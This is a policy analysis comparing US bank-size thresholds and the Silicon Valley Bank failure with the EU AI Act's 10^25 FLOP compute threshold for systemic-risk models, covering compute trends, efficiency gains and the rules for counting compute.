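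The EU's rebuttable presumption softens the cliff in a different way, because providers above the line can contest their place in the tier under *Article 52* of the EU AI Act. The Commission can also designate smaller models, so the developer that trimmed its data by 5% could not be sure of escaping the tier. The Act allows a provider whose model the Commission has designated individually to ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

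These procedures may release models more often than they add them. A provider above the threshold knows its model well and saves money if it wins its case. Hardly anyone has both the information and the incentive to argue for adding a model below the threshold. Coffee describes the same imbalance in banking. The Act partly addresses this through a scientific panel, which can alert the Commission to models it may have missed.

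## Did the higher threshold contribute to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank?

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) asked for a threshold of $250 billion, got it in 2018, and failed in March 2023 with about $212 billion in assets. Whether the higher threshold contributed to the failure depends on which rules SVB avoided because of it and whether any of them would have changed what the bank did. Critics of the 2018 Act often treat the sequence of events as enough to show that the Act was to blame, but most banks of that size survived under the same rules, and the rules SVB avoided might not have saved it.

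### How the bank failed

SVB's customers were mainly technology and life science companies. According to the Federal Reserve review led by Michael Barr, investors poured money into such companies between 2019 and 2021, the companies deposited it, and SVB tripled in size. Federal insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor, and the journalist Once (2026) reported in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* that 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured. Unlike a household with insured savings, a company that keeps next month's payroll in one uninsured account can't ignore rumours about its bank, and many of SVB's customers took advice from the same few investors.

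SVB put much of the new money into long-term bonds when interest rates were very low. Such bonds lose value when rates rise. For example, if new bonds start to pay 4% a year, a buyer will give only about $80 for every $100 of a ten-year bond that pays 1.5%. Banks can hedge against this, but SVB removed hedges as rates rose because they reduced its short-term profits. In April 2022 SVB was over its limit for interest rate risk, according to its own model. Management responded by changing the model's assumptions about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank.

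Funding for technology companies then slowed, and customers began to draw down their accounts. On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion in new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. Management expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, for a total of roughly 85% of deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days before it failed in 2008. California's bank regulator closed SVB on 10 March.

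Two days later, federal officials guaranteed every deposit at SVB and at Signature Bank in New York, which had also just failed. They did not protect shareholders. The law normally requires the FDIC to handle a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund the least, but the officials used an exception for failures that threaten the financial system. The FDIC first estimated that SVB's failure would cost the fund about $20 billion.

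### What the earlier rules would have required

For Barr's review, Federal Reserve staff worked out which requirements SVB would have faced if Congress had not passed the 2018 Act and regulators had not loosened their own rules afterwards.

| Requirement | What SVB faced | What it would have faced |
|---|---|---|
| First capital plan | April 2022 | April 2019 |
| Fed-run stress test | First in 2024, then every two years | First in 2020, then every year |
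| Stress test run by the bank | None after 2018 | Twice a year |
| Bank's own liquidity stress test | Quarterly, from the third quarter of 2022 | Monthly |
| LCR | None (a reduced version was due in late 2023) | Full version |
| Unrealized losses on securities available for sale | Left out of capital | Counted in capital |
| Living will for the holding company | None | From July 2019 |

Under the old rules, SVB, unlike most banks of its size, would have had to meet the full LCR and count unrealized losses in its capital, because its foreign exposure passed $10 billion in the second quarter of 2020. Fed staff add that SVB might have kept its foreign exposure below that threshold to avoid these requirements. If it had, the old rules would have been considerably milder for SVB than the table suggests.

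### Stress tests

The Fed would have tested SVB in 2020, 2021 and 2022 under the old timetable, but under the new one it had not tested the bank at all when the bank failed. But the Fed's tests at the time were designed around a different danger from rising yields. The severe scenario for 2022 was a deep recession in which the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell below 1%. Bonds gain value when yields fall, so SVB's portfolio would have looked healthier in the test just as actual yields were climbing towards 4%.

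The old stress tests could have caught the problem, because the Fed's middle scenario, which the 2018 Act stopped requiring, sometimes involved rising rates. In the 2015 version, for instance, higher inflation pushed up both short-term and long-term rates. But nobody can know whether the Fed would have included rising rates in the scenario for 2021 or 2022, when officials had expected low rates to last.

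The tests that SVB would have had to run itself were more promising, because the scenarios would have had to target its own weaknesses. A rise in interest rates was an obvious scenario for a bank with long-term bonds and nervous depositors. But the managers running that test would have been the ones who rewrote their interest rate model in April 2022 when they disliked its result. Fed staff claim only that the exercise may have helped SVB identify its risks, which seems about right.

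### Liquidity rules

The LCR is a simple ratio:

LCR = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net outflows over 30 days of stress

The full rule requires a ratio of at least 100%. The reduced version is easier to meet because it counts only 70% of the outflows. SVB would have passed the reduced test and failed the full one in every month from March 2022 to February 2023. Its reduced ratio stayed between 101.8% and 103.1%, probably because the rule limits how much of a subsidiary's surplus a holding company may count. Federal Reserve staff estimated its full ratio at 99.3% in March 2022, 73.2% in September and 82.6% in February 2023, when SVB was about $14 billion short of the liquid assets the full test required.

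An extra $14 billion would have helped, but not nearly enough to meet the run. A shortfall of that size at a ratio of 82.6% implies that the formula expected outflows of about

$14 billion ÷ (1 − 0.826) = $80 billion

If SVB had fully complied with the rule, it would have had about $80 billion in liquid assets, but its depositors withdrew or were about to withdraw more than $140 billion in two days. The rule assumes a smaller run spread over a month. It also allows a bank to meet the requirement with long-term government bonds at their market price, so SVB could have complied by buying more of the kind of asset that was losing value.

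The LCR might have helped more by revealing problems than by requiring SVB to hold liquid assets. A bank that stays below 100% for several days must give its supervisor a plan to recover, and SVB would have had to publish its ratio every quarter. The rule also requires a bank to show that it can turn its liquid assets into cash. In 2022, SVB did not test its ability to borrow from the discount window, the Fed's emergency lending facility, and in its last days it struggled to get the necessary collateral in place. According to Barr's review, better preparation would probably not have saved the bank but could have made its failure more orderly.

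There is good reason to doubt that another warning would have helped, though. SVB had to run liquidity stress tests from July 2022, and it failed them repeatedly. Management planned to arrange more borrowing but did not finish doing so, and it switched to less conservative assumptions in the tests. The shortfall broke a Federal Reserve regulation, and the Fed's review concluded that supervisors should have demanded immediate action. Instead, they accepted the bank's description of the problem as "operational". Monthly tests would have given supervisors more failed results, but they already had several.

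### Unrealized losses in capital

On their balance sheets, banks list bonds that are available for sale at market price and bonds they plan to hold to maturity at roughly what they paid. Before 2018, banks under the stricter rules had to subtract losses on their available-for-sale bonds from their capital. The same rule would have cut SVB's main measure of capital at the end of 2022 from $13.7 billion to $11.8 billion, or from 12.1% of risk-weighted assets to 10.4%. The minimum with the standard buffer was 7%, so the bank would still have looked well capitalized.

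SVB's much bigger losses were on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity. It reported about $15 billion of unrealized losses on them, more than the $13.7 billion in its main measure of capital. No US capital rule counted those losses, either before or after 2018. A stricter rule for available-for-sale securities would also have given SVB a reason to move more bonds into the held-to-maturity group, where their losses would not count.

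Even so, this rule might have prevented the announcement that set off the run. The $1.8 billion loss of 8 March was a shock partly because SVB had left it out of its regulatory capital. If the bank had already subtracted it, selling the securities would have left its capital ratio almost unchanged, and investors would have seen the ratio decline gradually over 2022. SVB might then have raised new capital months earlier, while people still trusted it, or depositors might have become frightened sooner, when the losses were smaller. Either outcome would probably have cost less.

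Three other rules would have made little difference. A living will for the holding company would have added little, because the bank held more than 98% of the company's assets and already had to file its own plan with the FDIC under a rule the Act did not change. The bank submitted its first plan in December 2022, three months before it failed. SVB would also have met the old rules' extra leverage requirement and a rule requiring stable funding over a one-year period.

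### Where the official reviews disagree

In April 2023, Barr gave four causes for SVB's failure. The bank's board and managers failed to manage their risks. Supervisors did not fully understand how vulnerable the bank was, and when they did find problems, they did not make the bank fix them fast enough. The fourth cause, in his view, was that the Fed's tailoring of its rules after the 2018 Act and a change in its supervisory stance had lowered standards and encouraged less assertive supervision.

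There is plenty of evidence that supervisors acted slowly. Examiners noticed weaknesses in SVB's handling of interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. They rated its liquidity "strong" in May 2021. They spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to improve, and the bank failed before they delivered it. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had cited 54 matters in all without ordering any change to the bank's securities holdings, according to EconoTimes' *BIS publishes speech on failures in Silicon Valley Bank oversight* (2026).

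The evidence that tailoring caused the slowness is weaker. Barr's staff wrote that supervisors did not want to appear to apply large-bank standards to a smaller bank too early "in light of policymaker directives". Interviewees described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more proof before acting, although no written policy required it. Bankregblog's post *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* called these conclusions the most interesting and also the most nebulous. It pointed out that investigators had found risk aversion and a culture of consensus among supervisors after the 2008 crisis, ten years before the Act.

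In a separate review published in September 2023, the Fed's inspector general also blamed SVB's managers, and found that supervision had not kept up as the bank grew and that the Fed had mishandled the bank's move from the regional to the large-bank supervisory group. Davis Polk, a law firm that advises large banks, considered this account more reliable than Barr's because the inspector general was more independent and had more time than Barr's staff. Davis Polk reasoned that regulators could fairly ask whether to change tailoring if it was a major reason for the delays. The inspector general's account points to the Fed's supervision instead.

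The GAO, Congress's audit agency, offered another explanation that does not depend on the 2018 Act. It said that the Fed's procedures often did not specify when examiners should move from a warning to an enforcement action, and lacked measurable criteria for doing so. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors needed to focus on core financial risks, and that tougher supervision or more rules would not be enough. Both points fit what happened at SVB, where examiners issued dozens of findings while the main danger grew.

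Bowman wanted a new investigation from the start. In a June 2023 Federal Reserve speech, she objected that Barr's review had relied on a limited number of unnamed sources and that other members of the Fed's board could not contribute. After she became vice chair for supervision, the Fed assigned a new investigation to the consulting firm Starling. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* states that the aim was to look at events more objectively with some distance, and not to assign blame.

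Bowman (2026), in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*, announced the first results on 18 September. According to those findings, supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's vulnerabilities by March 2022 but did not act, because examiners had long thought it safer to do nothing than to risk a mistake and because it was unclear who could make decisions. According to Once, Bowman said, "The delays in supervisory action were not caused by the regulatory tailoring mandate."

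That sentence is limited to the delays, so it does not address whether SVB would have been stronger with a full LCR or earlier capital planning. It is also limited to what Congress ordered, while Barr had blamed the way the Fed chose to carry it out. Bowman also cleared Randal Quarles, the vice chair for supervision who had led the 2019 changes, partly because he left that post in October 2021, before the vulnerabilities became most apparent. But a lighter approach can outlast the official who introduced it, and SVB had done most of its growing by the time he left.

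Barr's staff thought social media had fuelled the run, but Charles River Associates, a consultancy that Starling hired, found that 96% of the social media activity about it came after failure was inevitable, though investors could still have warned one another privately. According to Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026), the Starling review also listed three financial causes of the failure: unrealized losses greater than the bank's capital, deposits that were likely to run, and poor preparation for borrowing from the discount window. The old rules would have done little about the first two but would have helped somewhat with the third.

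People disagree about how much weight the review deserves. Its first stage assessed the conclusions of three earlier government reviews (Campbell, 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*), so it was mostly a new reading of existing evidence. The Fed did not release the full text with Bowman's speech, and Starling said it could not share the text without its client's permission. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, called the review an attempt to rewrite history to justify more deregulation. Stephen Scott, an investigator hired for the review, had said in June that it focused on "facts, not politics", but some observers doubted this (Campbell, 2026, *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*).

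Senators had raised a conflict of interest before any results appeared. In a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, they told Bowman that Starling seemed deeply connected to Quarles and noted that she had voted for the 2019 rule. In a second letter in July, they asked the inspector general whether the exercise was a waste, since at least three government reviews already existed. Barr also had an interest, because he had led Fed supervision for the last eight months before SVB failed, and a finding that blamed his predecessor's policy was convenient for him. These interests don't justify discarding either account, but the inspector general had the least at stake.

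Starling's second report, published on 30 November 2026, drew on interviews with current and former Fed officials. 中财网's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026), a Chinese news item, describes it as one of four, with the last due in early 2027. According to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026), the report's main conclusion was that supervisors had taken substantial action but had not resolved the vulnerabilities, because the Fed's board in Washington and the regional Reserve Banks shared responsibility and authority. Of the four people who had held or performed the vice chair's job, three thought it carried executive power over supervision and one thought that power was spread across the system. Such disagreement over who is in charge would probably slow the Fed under any threshold.

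### Three different claims about the 2018 Act

The evidence that SVB would have survived under the old rules is weak, although this is what some people mean when they connect the Act to the bank's failure. SVB would have passed several of the old tests, and the others would not have counted its largest losses. Even Barr's review conceded that higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", a passage the ABA Banking Journal quoted.

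There is good evidence for a more modest claim, that the Act and the Fed's later rules made the failure more likely or more costly, though no one can say by how much. SVB grew from about $50 billion to more than $200 billion while few of the enhanced standards applied to it. Under the old rules it would have had to hold more liquid assets, count some of its losses and start capital planning three years earlier. It might have avoided the strictest of these requirements by shrinking its foreign business. It would also have had to show that it could raise cash in an emergency. Each requirement would have made the bank somewhat safer or its collapse somewhat more orderly. The Budget Office had predicted such an effect in 2018.

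Economic growth does not fully explain this reduction in coverage. If the original $50 billion threshold had risen with GDP, it would have been about $71 billion in 2020, and SVB had about $116 billion in assets at the end of that year. A threshold adjusted for GDP would have covered SVB before its largest year of growth, so the part of the increase that left SVB out was erosion.

The remaining claim is that the Act changed how supervisors behaved. This is hardest to judge in 2022, when the bank was already above $100 billion and supervisors had all the power they needed. Old habits of caution, vague procedures and divided authority can explain most of that year's delay. SVB's first downgrade since 2017 came in August 2022, a month after Barr took office, but this is weak evidence that leadership mattered because a six-month waiver for the new ratings also ended that month.

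The argument that a higher threshold contributed to the failure is stronger for the years before 2021, but it concerns a different threshold. In 2018 the Fed raised the asset threshold for its large-bank supervision group from $50 billion to $100 billion. SVB therefore stayed in the regional group until February 2021, with about eight supervisors instead of the twenty it had afterwards. Some came from teams that normally examined much smaller banks. They used measures suited to those banks, such as the share of funding from "core" deposits, and SVB scored well because this measure counted its large uninsured accounts as stable. SVB kept its good ratings when it moved to the large-bank group, and the new team hesitated to reverse them so soon.

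CLS Blue Sky Blog's *When Tailored Bank Supervision Becomes Structured Delay* calls this problem a "hidden grace period", because a fast-growing bank gets time to adjust at each tier just when its risks are increasing. Grace periods existed before the Act, but under the old threshold SVB would have used up its grace period by the time it reached $60 billion or $70 billion in assets. Under the new one, it was still waiting for its first Fed-run stress test at $212 billion. So the inspector general's finding that the transition was badly handled, which people often cite against Barr, partly supports the view that the thresholds mattered.

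### What the guarantee implies about banks below $250 billion

Becker had told the Senate in 2015 that SVB's activities were low-risk, and supporters of the 2018 Act described regional banks as too simple to endanger the system. In a single weekend in March 2023, federal officials decided that two of them, SVB and Signature, did endanger it. SVB was below the new automatic threshold, and Signature, with about $110 billion, was roughly half SVB's size. In his review, Barr faulted the Fed for not anticipating the systemic threat (Zahn, 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*).

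A guarantee shows what officials feared, but not what would have happened without it. Officials may have overestimated the danger, since they had little time and many influential companies and investors had money at SVB. Another possibility is that neither bank was dangerous on its own and the threat came from the number of similar banks. US banks had roughly $620 billion of unrealized losses on securities at the end of 2022, so depositors who saw SVB fail had reason to worry about their own bank. If the threat came from these shared losses, a $50 billion threshold would also have missed much of the problem, because smaller banks held bonds that had lost value.

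Most of the enhanced standards would not have applied to Signature even under the original $50 billion threshold, because section 165 covered bank holding companies and Signature did not have a holding company.

The 2018 Act made light treatment the default for banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets. That default is harder to defend after the guarantee, because large depositors at banks of this size may now expect a rescue too and watch their bank less closely. Supervisors then have to monitor these banks more closely themselves, and lighter rules give them fewer tools to do it.

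## Does a fixed compute threshold tighten or loosen over time?

Growth and inflation bring more banks above a fixed threshold over time. Technical progress has two opposing effects on a fixed compute threshold. Developers use more compute every year, which brings more models above the threshold, but they also need less compute to reach the same ability, so equally capable models can fall below it.

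### More models above the line

The compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI, last updated these figures in November 2026. Developers use more and better chips and run them for longer, and training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year.

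The largest training runs with public estimates are consistent with this rate. In December 2023, the month EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and is the largest known run, according to Epoch AI. A tenfold increase in 19 months is about 4.3 times a year, within Epoch's range of four to six. Growth since then is harder to measure because the leading developers seldom publish their training compute.

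Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries, about four of which had come out by the end of 2023. Epoch estimates that only two of them, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, exceed 10^26. Adding Grok 4, which is missing from the list, would bring the totals to 34 and three. Another 22 models are probably under 10^25, but Epoch can't be sure. Most of the estimates are rough. When a developer says little about training, Epoch often infers compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by an average factor of 2.2 when Epoch tested it on models whose compute it knew. In November 2026 the newest entries were still from mid-2025, so the real number is almost certainly higher.

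Two forecasts from spring 2025 showed rapid growth in the number of models above compute thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, assumed that total AI compute would grow about fourfold a year. They allotted 30% to 40% of it to training models for release, then divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in recent years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) based its forecast on how much developers would spend on the largest training run and how many other models would come close to it in compute. In the table, the 2028 forecast and its 90% range are from Kumar and Manning. The 2027 and 2030 forecasts are from Epoch, and their ranges run from its conservative scenario to its aggressive one.

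| Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (estimate) | About 30 | 2 |
| Mid-2025 (Epoch's list plus Grok 4) | 34 | 3 |
| Start of 2027 (forecast) | – | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| End of 2028 (forecast) | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Start of 2030 (forecast) | – | Over 200 (61 to 528) |

The forecasts are hard to check because there is no complete count for 2026. If the totals grew at a steady rate between April 2025 and the end of 2028, Kumar and Manning's middle figures would imply about 65 models above 10^25 and 11 above 10^26 at the end of 2026. Bertuzzi's April 2026 report that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 is consistent with the first figure. But only three models are known to be above 10^26, far fewer than 11 or Epoch's 30. Secrecy must explain part of the gap, since Epoch can only list models whose compute it can estimate. There may also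 be fewer such models than forecast, because at least one leading developer spent part of 2025 improving smaller models instead of training bigger ones.

These totals are also only a loose guide to the AI Office's workload. They include old models that hardly anyone uses and Chinese models that may never reach the EU market. But neither forecast includes adapted versions made by other companies. Epoch also counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further.

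### The same ability from less compute

Researchers measure the opposite trend by estimating how much less training compute a developer needs each year to reach a given level of ability. They agree that the amount falls quickly but disagree widely about the rate.

*Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025) lists an older Epoch AI estimate, based on how well models predict text, that the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch and Google DeepMind, put many benchmarks on a single scale and found a faster rate, though one broadly in line with earlier work. Epoch's latest figure is in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by its researcher Anson Ho. Ho's best guess is a tenfold reduction each year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold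 and fiftyfold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest of these central estimates. MIRI, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of more advanced AI, tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each of several levels of ability, and measured how fast that record fell. The median across these levels was about 16-fold a year, and the 60-fold figure in the title comes from giving some levels more weight than others. Ho finds this general method noisy because each trend line rests on a handful of models, and he mentions one such estimate of 30,000-fold a year. But he is not much more confident in the alternatives and calls the overall evidence "pretty shoddy". He blames both the secrecy about compute and benchmarks that go out of date too quickly to show a long trend.

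The causes of the gain matter for regulation, as well as its rate. Ho thinks much of the gain comes from better training data, including data generated by other models. One technique is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the compute. If most of the gain comes this way, a capable model trained with little compute often depends on a larger one that is already above the threshold, and safety work on the larger model may carry over to some extent.

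Efficiency gains from new methods may also grow with the size of the training run. Epoch AI's Ho describes an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. These runs were tiny, and nobody knows whether the pattern continues at 10^25 FLOP. If it does, small developers benefit less from new methods than the average rate implies, and fewer dangerous models will appear far below the threshold.

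Several recent models are consistent with the trend but don't establish its speed. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training on a smaller model. GPT-5 probably still took more than the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which work through a problem step by step before answering, below the threshold because they are small. DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less compute, and none of its models is among Epoch's 33. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, roughly 3% of the EU threshold, but scores much better on a broad test of academic knowledge. Ho estimates a rate of only two to five times a year from that pair and similar models.

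### Two ways to update the 2023 threshold

Suppose the EU had decided in December 2023 to index 10^25 FLOP and now, three years later, has to work out the new number. It could keep the threshold in proportion to the largest training runs, which makes a frontier index. Or it could keep the threshold at the compute needed for the same ability as in 2023, which makes a capability index. With Epoch's growth rate of five for training runs and Ho's rate of ten for efficiency, the results are:

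frontier index: 10^25 × 5^3 = 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP

capability index: 10^25 ÷ 10^3 = 10^22 FLOP

One result is 125,000 times the other, although both start from the same number and date. The table also includes the ends of the ranges that Epoch and Ho give.

| Index | Slow | Central | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier (4, 5 or 6 times a year) | 6.4 × 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^27 |
| Capability (2, 10 or 50 times a year) | 1.25 × 10^24 | 10^22 | 8 × 10^19 |

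Neither central figure would make a sensible legal threshold. In 2023, the EU's threshold was one fifth of the compute used to train Gemini 1.0 Ultra. For 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP to be one fifth of the largest run today, someone must have trained a model with about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, 12 times the compute of the largest known run, Grok 4. If the EU indexed its threshold to Grok 4 instead of the trend, the threshold would be only 10^26 FLOP.

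Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train and that GPT-5 took less. If so, even raising the threshold to 10^26 would have released GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model, from the presumption in 2025, although it was plainly among the most advanced models in the world. The largest training run sets a frontier index, but the developer with that run need not have the most capable model.

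The capability index fails in another way, by putting the systemic-risk threshold at 10^22 FLOP. That is lower than the threshold for the ordinary duties, because the European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose only above 10^23 FLOP. By Epoch AI's count, at least 324 models were already above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025. It is also doubtful that anyone can match the best models of 2023 with 10^22 FLOP. The gpt-oss comparison, with its rate of two to five times a year, would put the new threshold between 8 × 10^22 and 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP. The upper part of that range is easier to believe, especially if small runs gain less from new methods, but even the top of the range would lower the EU threshold to about an eighth of its present level.

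A frontier index keeps the number of covered models small enough for the regulator to look closely at each one, and it spares developers who are well behind the leaders. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold at one tenth of the largest run would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), one of the outside studies for the Commission's research centre, similarly recommends using compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because efficiency gains make it increasingly difficult to track a fixed level of ability with compute. New dangers are also most likely to appear first in the leading models.

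A capability index protects people from a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, however many models have it. But the number of covered models could rise into the thousands. By then, duties on each developer may achieve little, and governments would do better to strengthen defences, for instance by checking orders for synthetic DNA.

The AI Act does not clearly support one over the other. In the European Commission's July 2026 copy of the law, Article 51 still sets the threshold at 10^25 and lists algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of reasons to change it. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise the threshold because it makes large runs cheaper, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it because they reduce the compute needed for a given ability. The Commission's view that the tier has no fixed level of capability supports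 the frontier index, but even on that view a better algorithm can put one of the leading models below the threshold.

Bank thresholds have no close equivalent to the capability index. As long as the economy grows, GDP indexing, the closest thing to a frontier index, can only raise them. A bank's assets also directly limit some of the harm it can do, since a bank with $50 billion can't lose $500 billion of its creditors' money, whereas compute is only one input to a model's abilities. The closest parallel is faster bank runs. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors withdrew their money much faster than Washington Mutual's had in 2008, so a bank of a given size may be more fragile than it used to be. That could justify a lower threshold, but this fragility doesn't increase at a steady yearly rate, and it doesn't let a small bank do as much damage as a very large one.

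### What the compute count leaves out

The legal compute count depends on which operations a developer has to include. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers should include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with exceptions.

The Act counts compute from activities that improve a model before deployment, so it leaves out compute at the time of use. The invented model with 200 billion parameters from the first section needs about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 4 × 10^14 FLOP. If the model instead reasons for 100,000 tokens before it answers, the total is 4 × 10^16, and it may solve a problem it would otherwise have got wrong. Its training compute is 1.2 × 10^25 in both cases. The extra training that teaches a model to reason does count, and the practice answers it generates during that training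 seem to count too. Erben and colleagues say that developments of this kind have weakened the link between compute and capability, and that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

This omission appears to be large. Epoch AI found that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. The best models' scores on Epoch's combined capability measure have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

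For distillation, the developer leaves out the compute that went into the parent model. Suppose a company has a parent with 1 trillion parameters, which took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The parent writes 1 trillion tokens of private training text, and the company uses that text and other data, 8 trillion tokens in all, to train a smaller model with 100 billion parameters:

writing the text: 2 × 10^12 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

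training the smaller model: 6 × 10^11 × 8 × 10^12 = 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The total of 6.8 × 10^24 is below the threshold, although the smaller model may have gained many of the parent's capabilities. The exception is still reasonable, because if the parent's compute counted, every small model that learned from a large one would be in the systemic-risk tier, including many that could do no serious harm.

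The compute used to generate synthetic data (training material generated by a model) counts only if the data is private. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. The European Commission excludes synthetic data that anyone can download, because a developer may not be able to tell it apart from other public material. A company could apparently reduce its count by publishing its synthetic data, but its competitors could then use the data too.

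Developers can also leave out failed experiments, safety tests and exploratory research that leads to more efficient methods. A company might therefore use 10^26 FLOP to find out how to train a powerful model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and only the second figure would count toward the threshold.

### The one-third rule for modified models

Many companies start from someone else's model and train it further. Under the guidelines of July 2025, such a company normally becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. A company that adapts a model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP could add up to 10^25 FLOP of its own before it took on any duties. If it can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the systemic-risk tier. If it exceeds the limit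 when modifying a model from that tier, the Commission presumes that the modified model belongs there too, and the company must take on the tier's duties.

The Commission chose a ratio because training a large model on the same additional data takes more compute than training a small one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies will become providers by modifying a model only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines say that few modifications may currently be large enough to qualify, and describe the rule as mainly for the future.

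The one-third rule adjusts automatically to the size of the original model but not to better methods. A third is a very high bar when a little extra training can teach a model to reason, or remove its refusal to help with dangerous requests. The rule can also miss a model that two companies train in turn. Suppose one company releases an open model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and another adds 2 × 10^24. The combined total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the threshold, but the addition is less than a third of the original, so by the numbers neither company has the extra duties. If the original developer had done the additional training itself, it would have crossed the threshold, because the European Commission treats a provider's own later work as part of the same model. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the Commission could still look at the result or designate the model if it noticed the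 case.

### What would count as erosion

Raising the EU threshold would be erosion if it removed a model as capable as the current leaders. By Epoch's estimates, raising it to 10^26 in mid-2025 would alone have done so. The same increase could be recalibration if the Commission designated the leading models that fell below the new threshold. Someone who reads the Act as protection against particular harms would also want better defences against each released model.

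Coverage can shrink even if nobody changes the threshold. Suppose a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026 is no more capable than the best models of 2023. On the Commission's reading, the tier moves with the frontier, so leaving this model out is not a gap. On the reading based on harm, it is a gap if the capabilities of 2023 were already dangerous. On both readings, leaving out a model below 10^25 FLOP that matches the best models of 2026 is a gap. If the Commission knows about such a model and does not designate it, its inaction has eroded the tier.

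A fixed threshold can also weaken oversight by covering too many models. If the AI Office had enough staff to examine 30 models thoroughly and the total rose to Kumar and Manning's figure of 165, the average model would get less than a fifth of the attention.

The Commission could also loosen the threshold less visibly, by changing the rules for counting compute. Suppose it let developers leave out all synthetic data, private as well as public. The company with the 1-trillion-parameter parent model could then subtract 2 × 10^24 FLOP from its count and train a larger model before reaching 10^25. Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act that changes the threshold, but the Commission can amend its guidelines on its own, and it has already warned in them that the list of exclusions may change as technology evolves.

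## Has EU simplification weakened the systemic-risk tier for AI models?

In July 2026 the EU completed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the AI Act. It postponed many of the Act's duties, relaxed some others and added two bans, but it did not change the 10^25 FLOP threshold or the extra duties for models above it. The systemic-risk tier could still weaken, because the Commission can raise the threshold without a new law and decides how firmly to enforce the duties.

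### A compromise from 2023

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI mainly by use. It would have banned a few uses and set strict rules for high-risk ones, such as hiring and policing. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations.

That chapter was still in doubt in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models, the term then used for large general-purpose models. The three governments wanted the law to regulate uses of AI and leave the models' developers to follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were start-ups that hoped to compete with the American developers. Parliament insisted on binding rules.

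In December the negotiators agreed on modest duties for every provider of a general-purpose model and heavier ones for providers of the most advanced models. By Epoch AI's count, only about four models had passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of that year. The threshold therefore gave Parliament its binding rules while sparing the European start-ups the heavier duties, at least for a time. The codes of conduct became a voluntary code of practice that providers can use to show they are meeting their legal duties.

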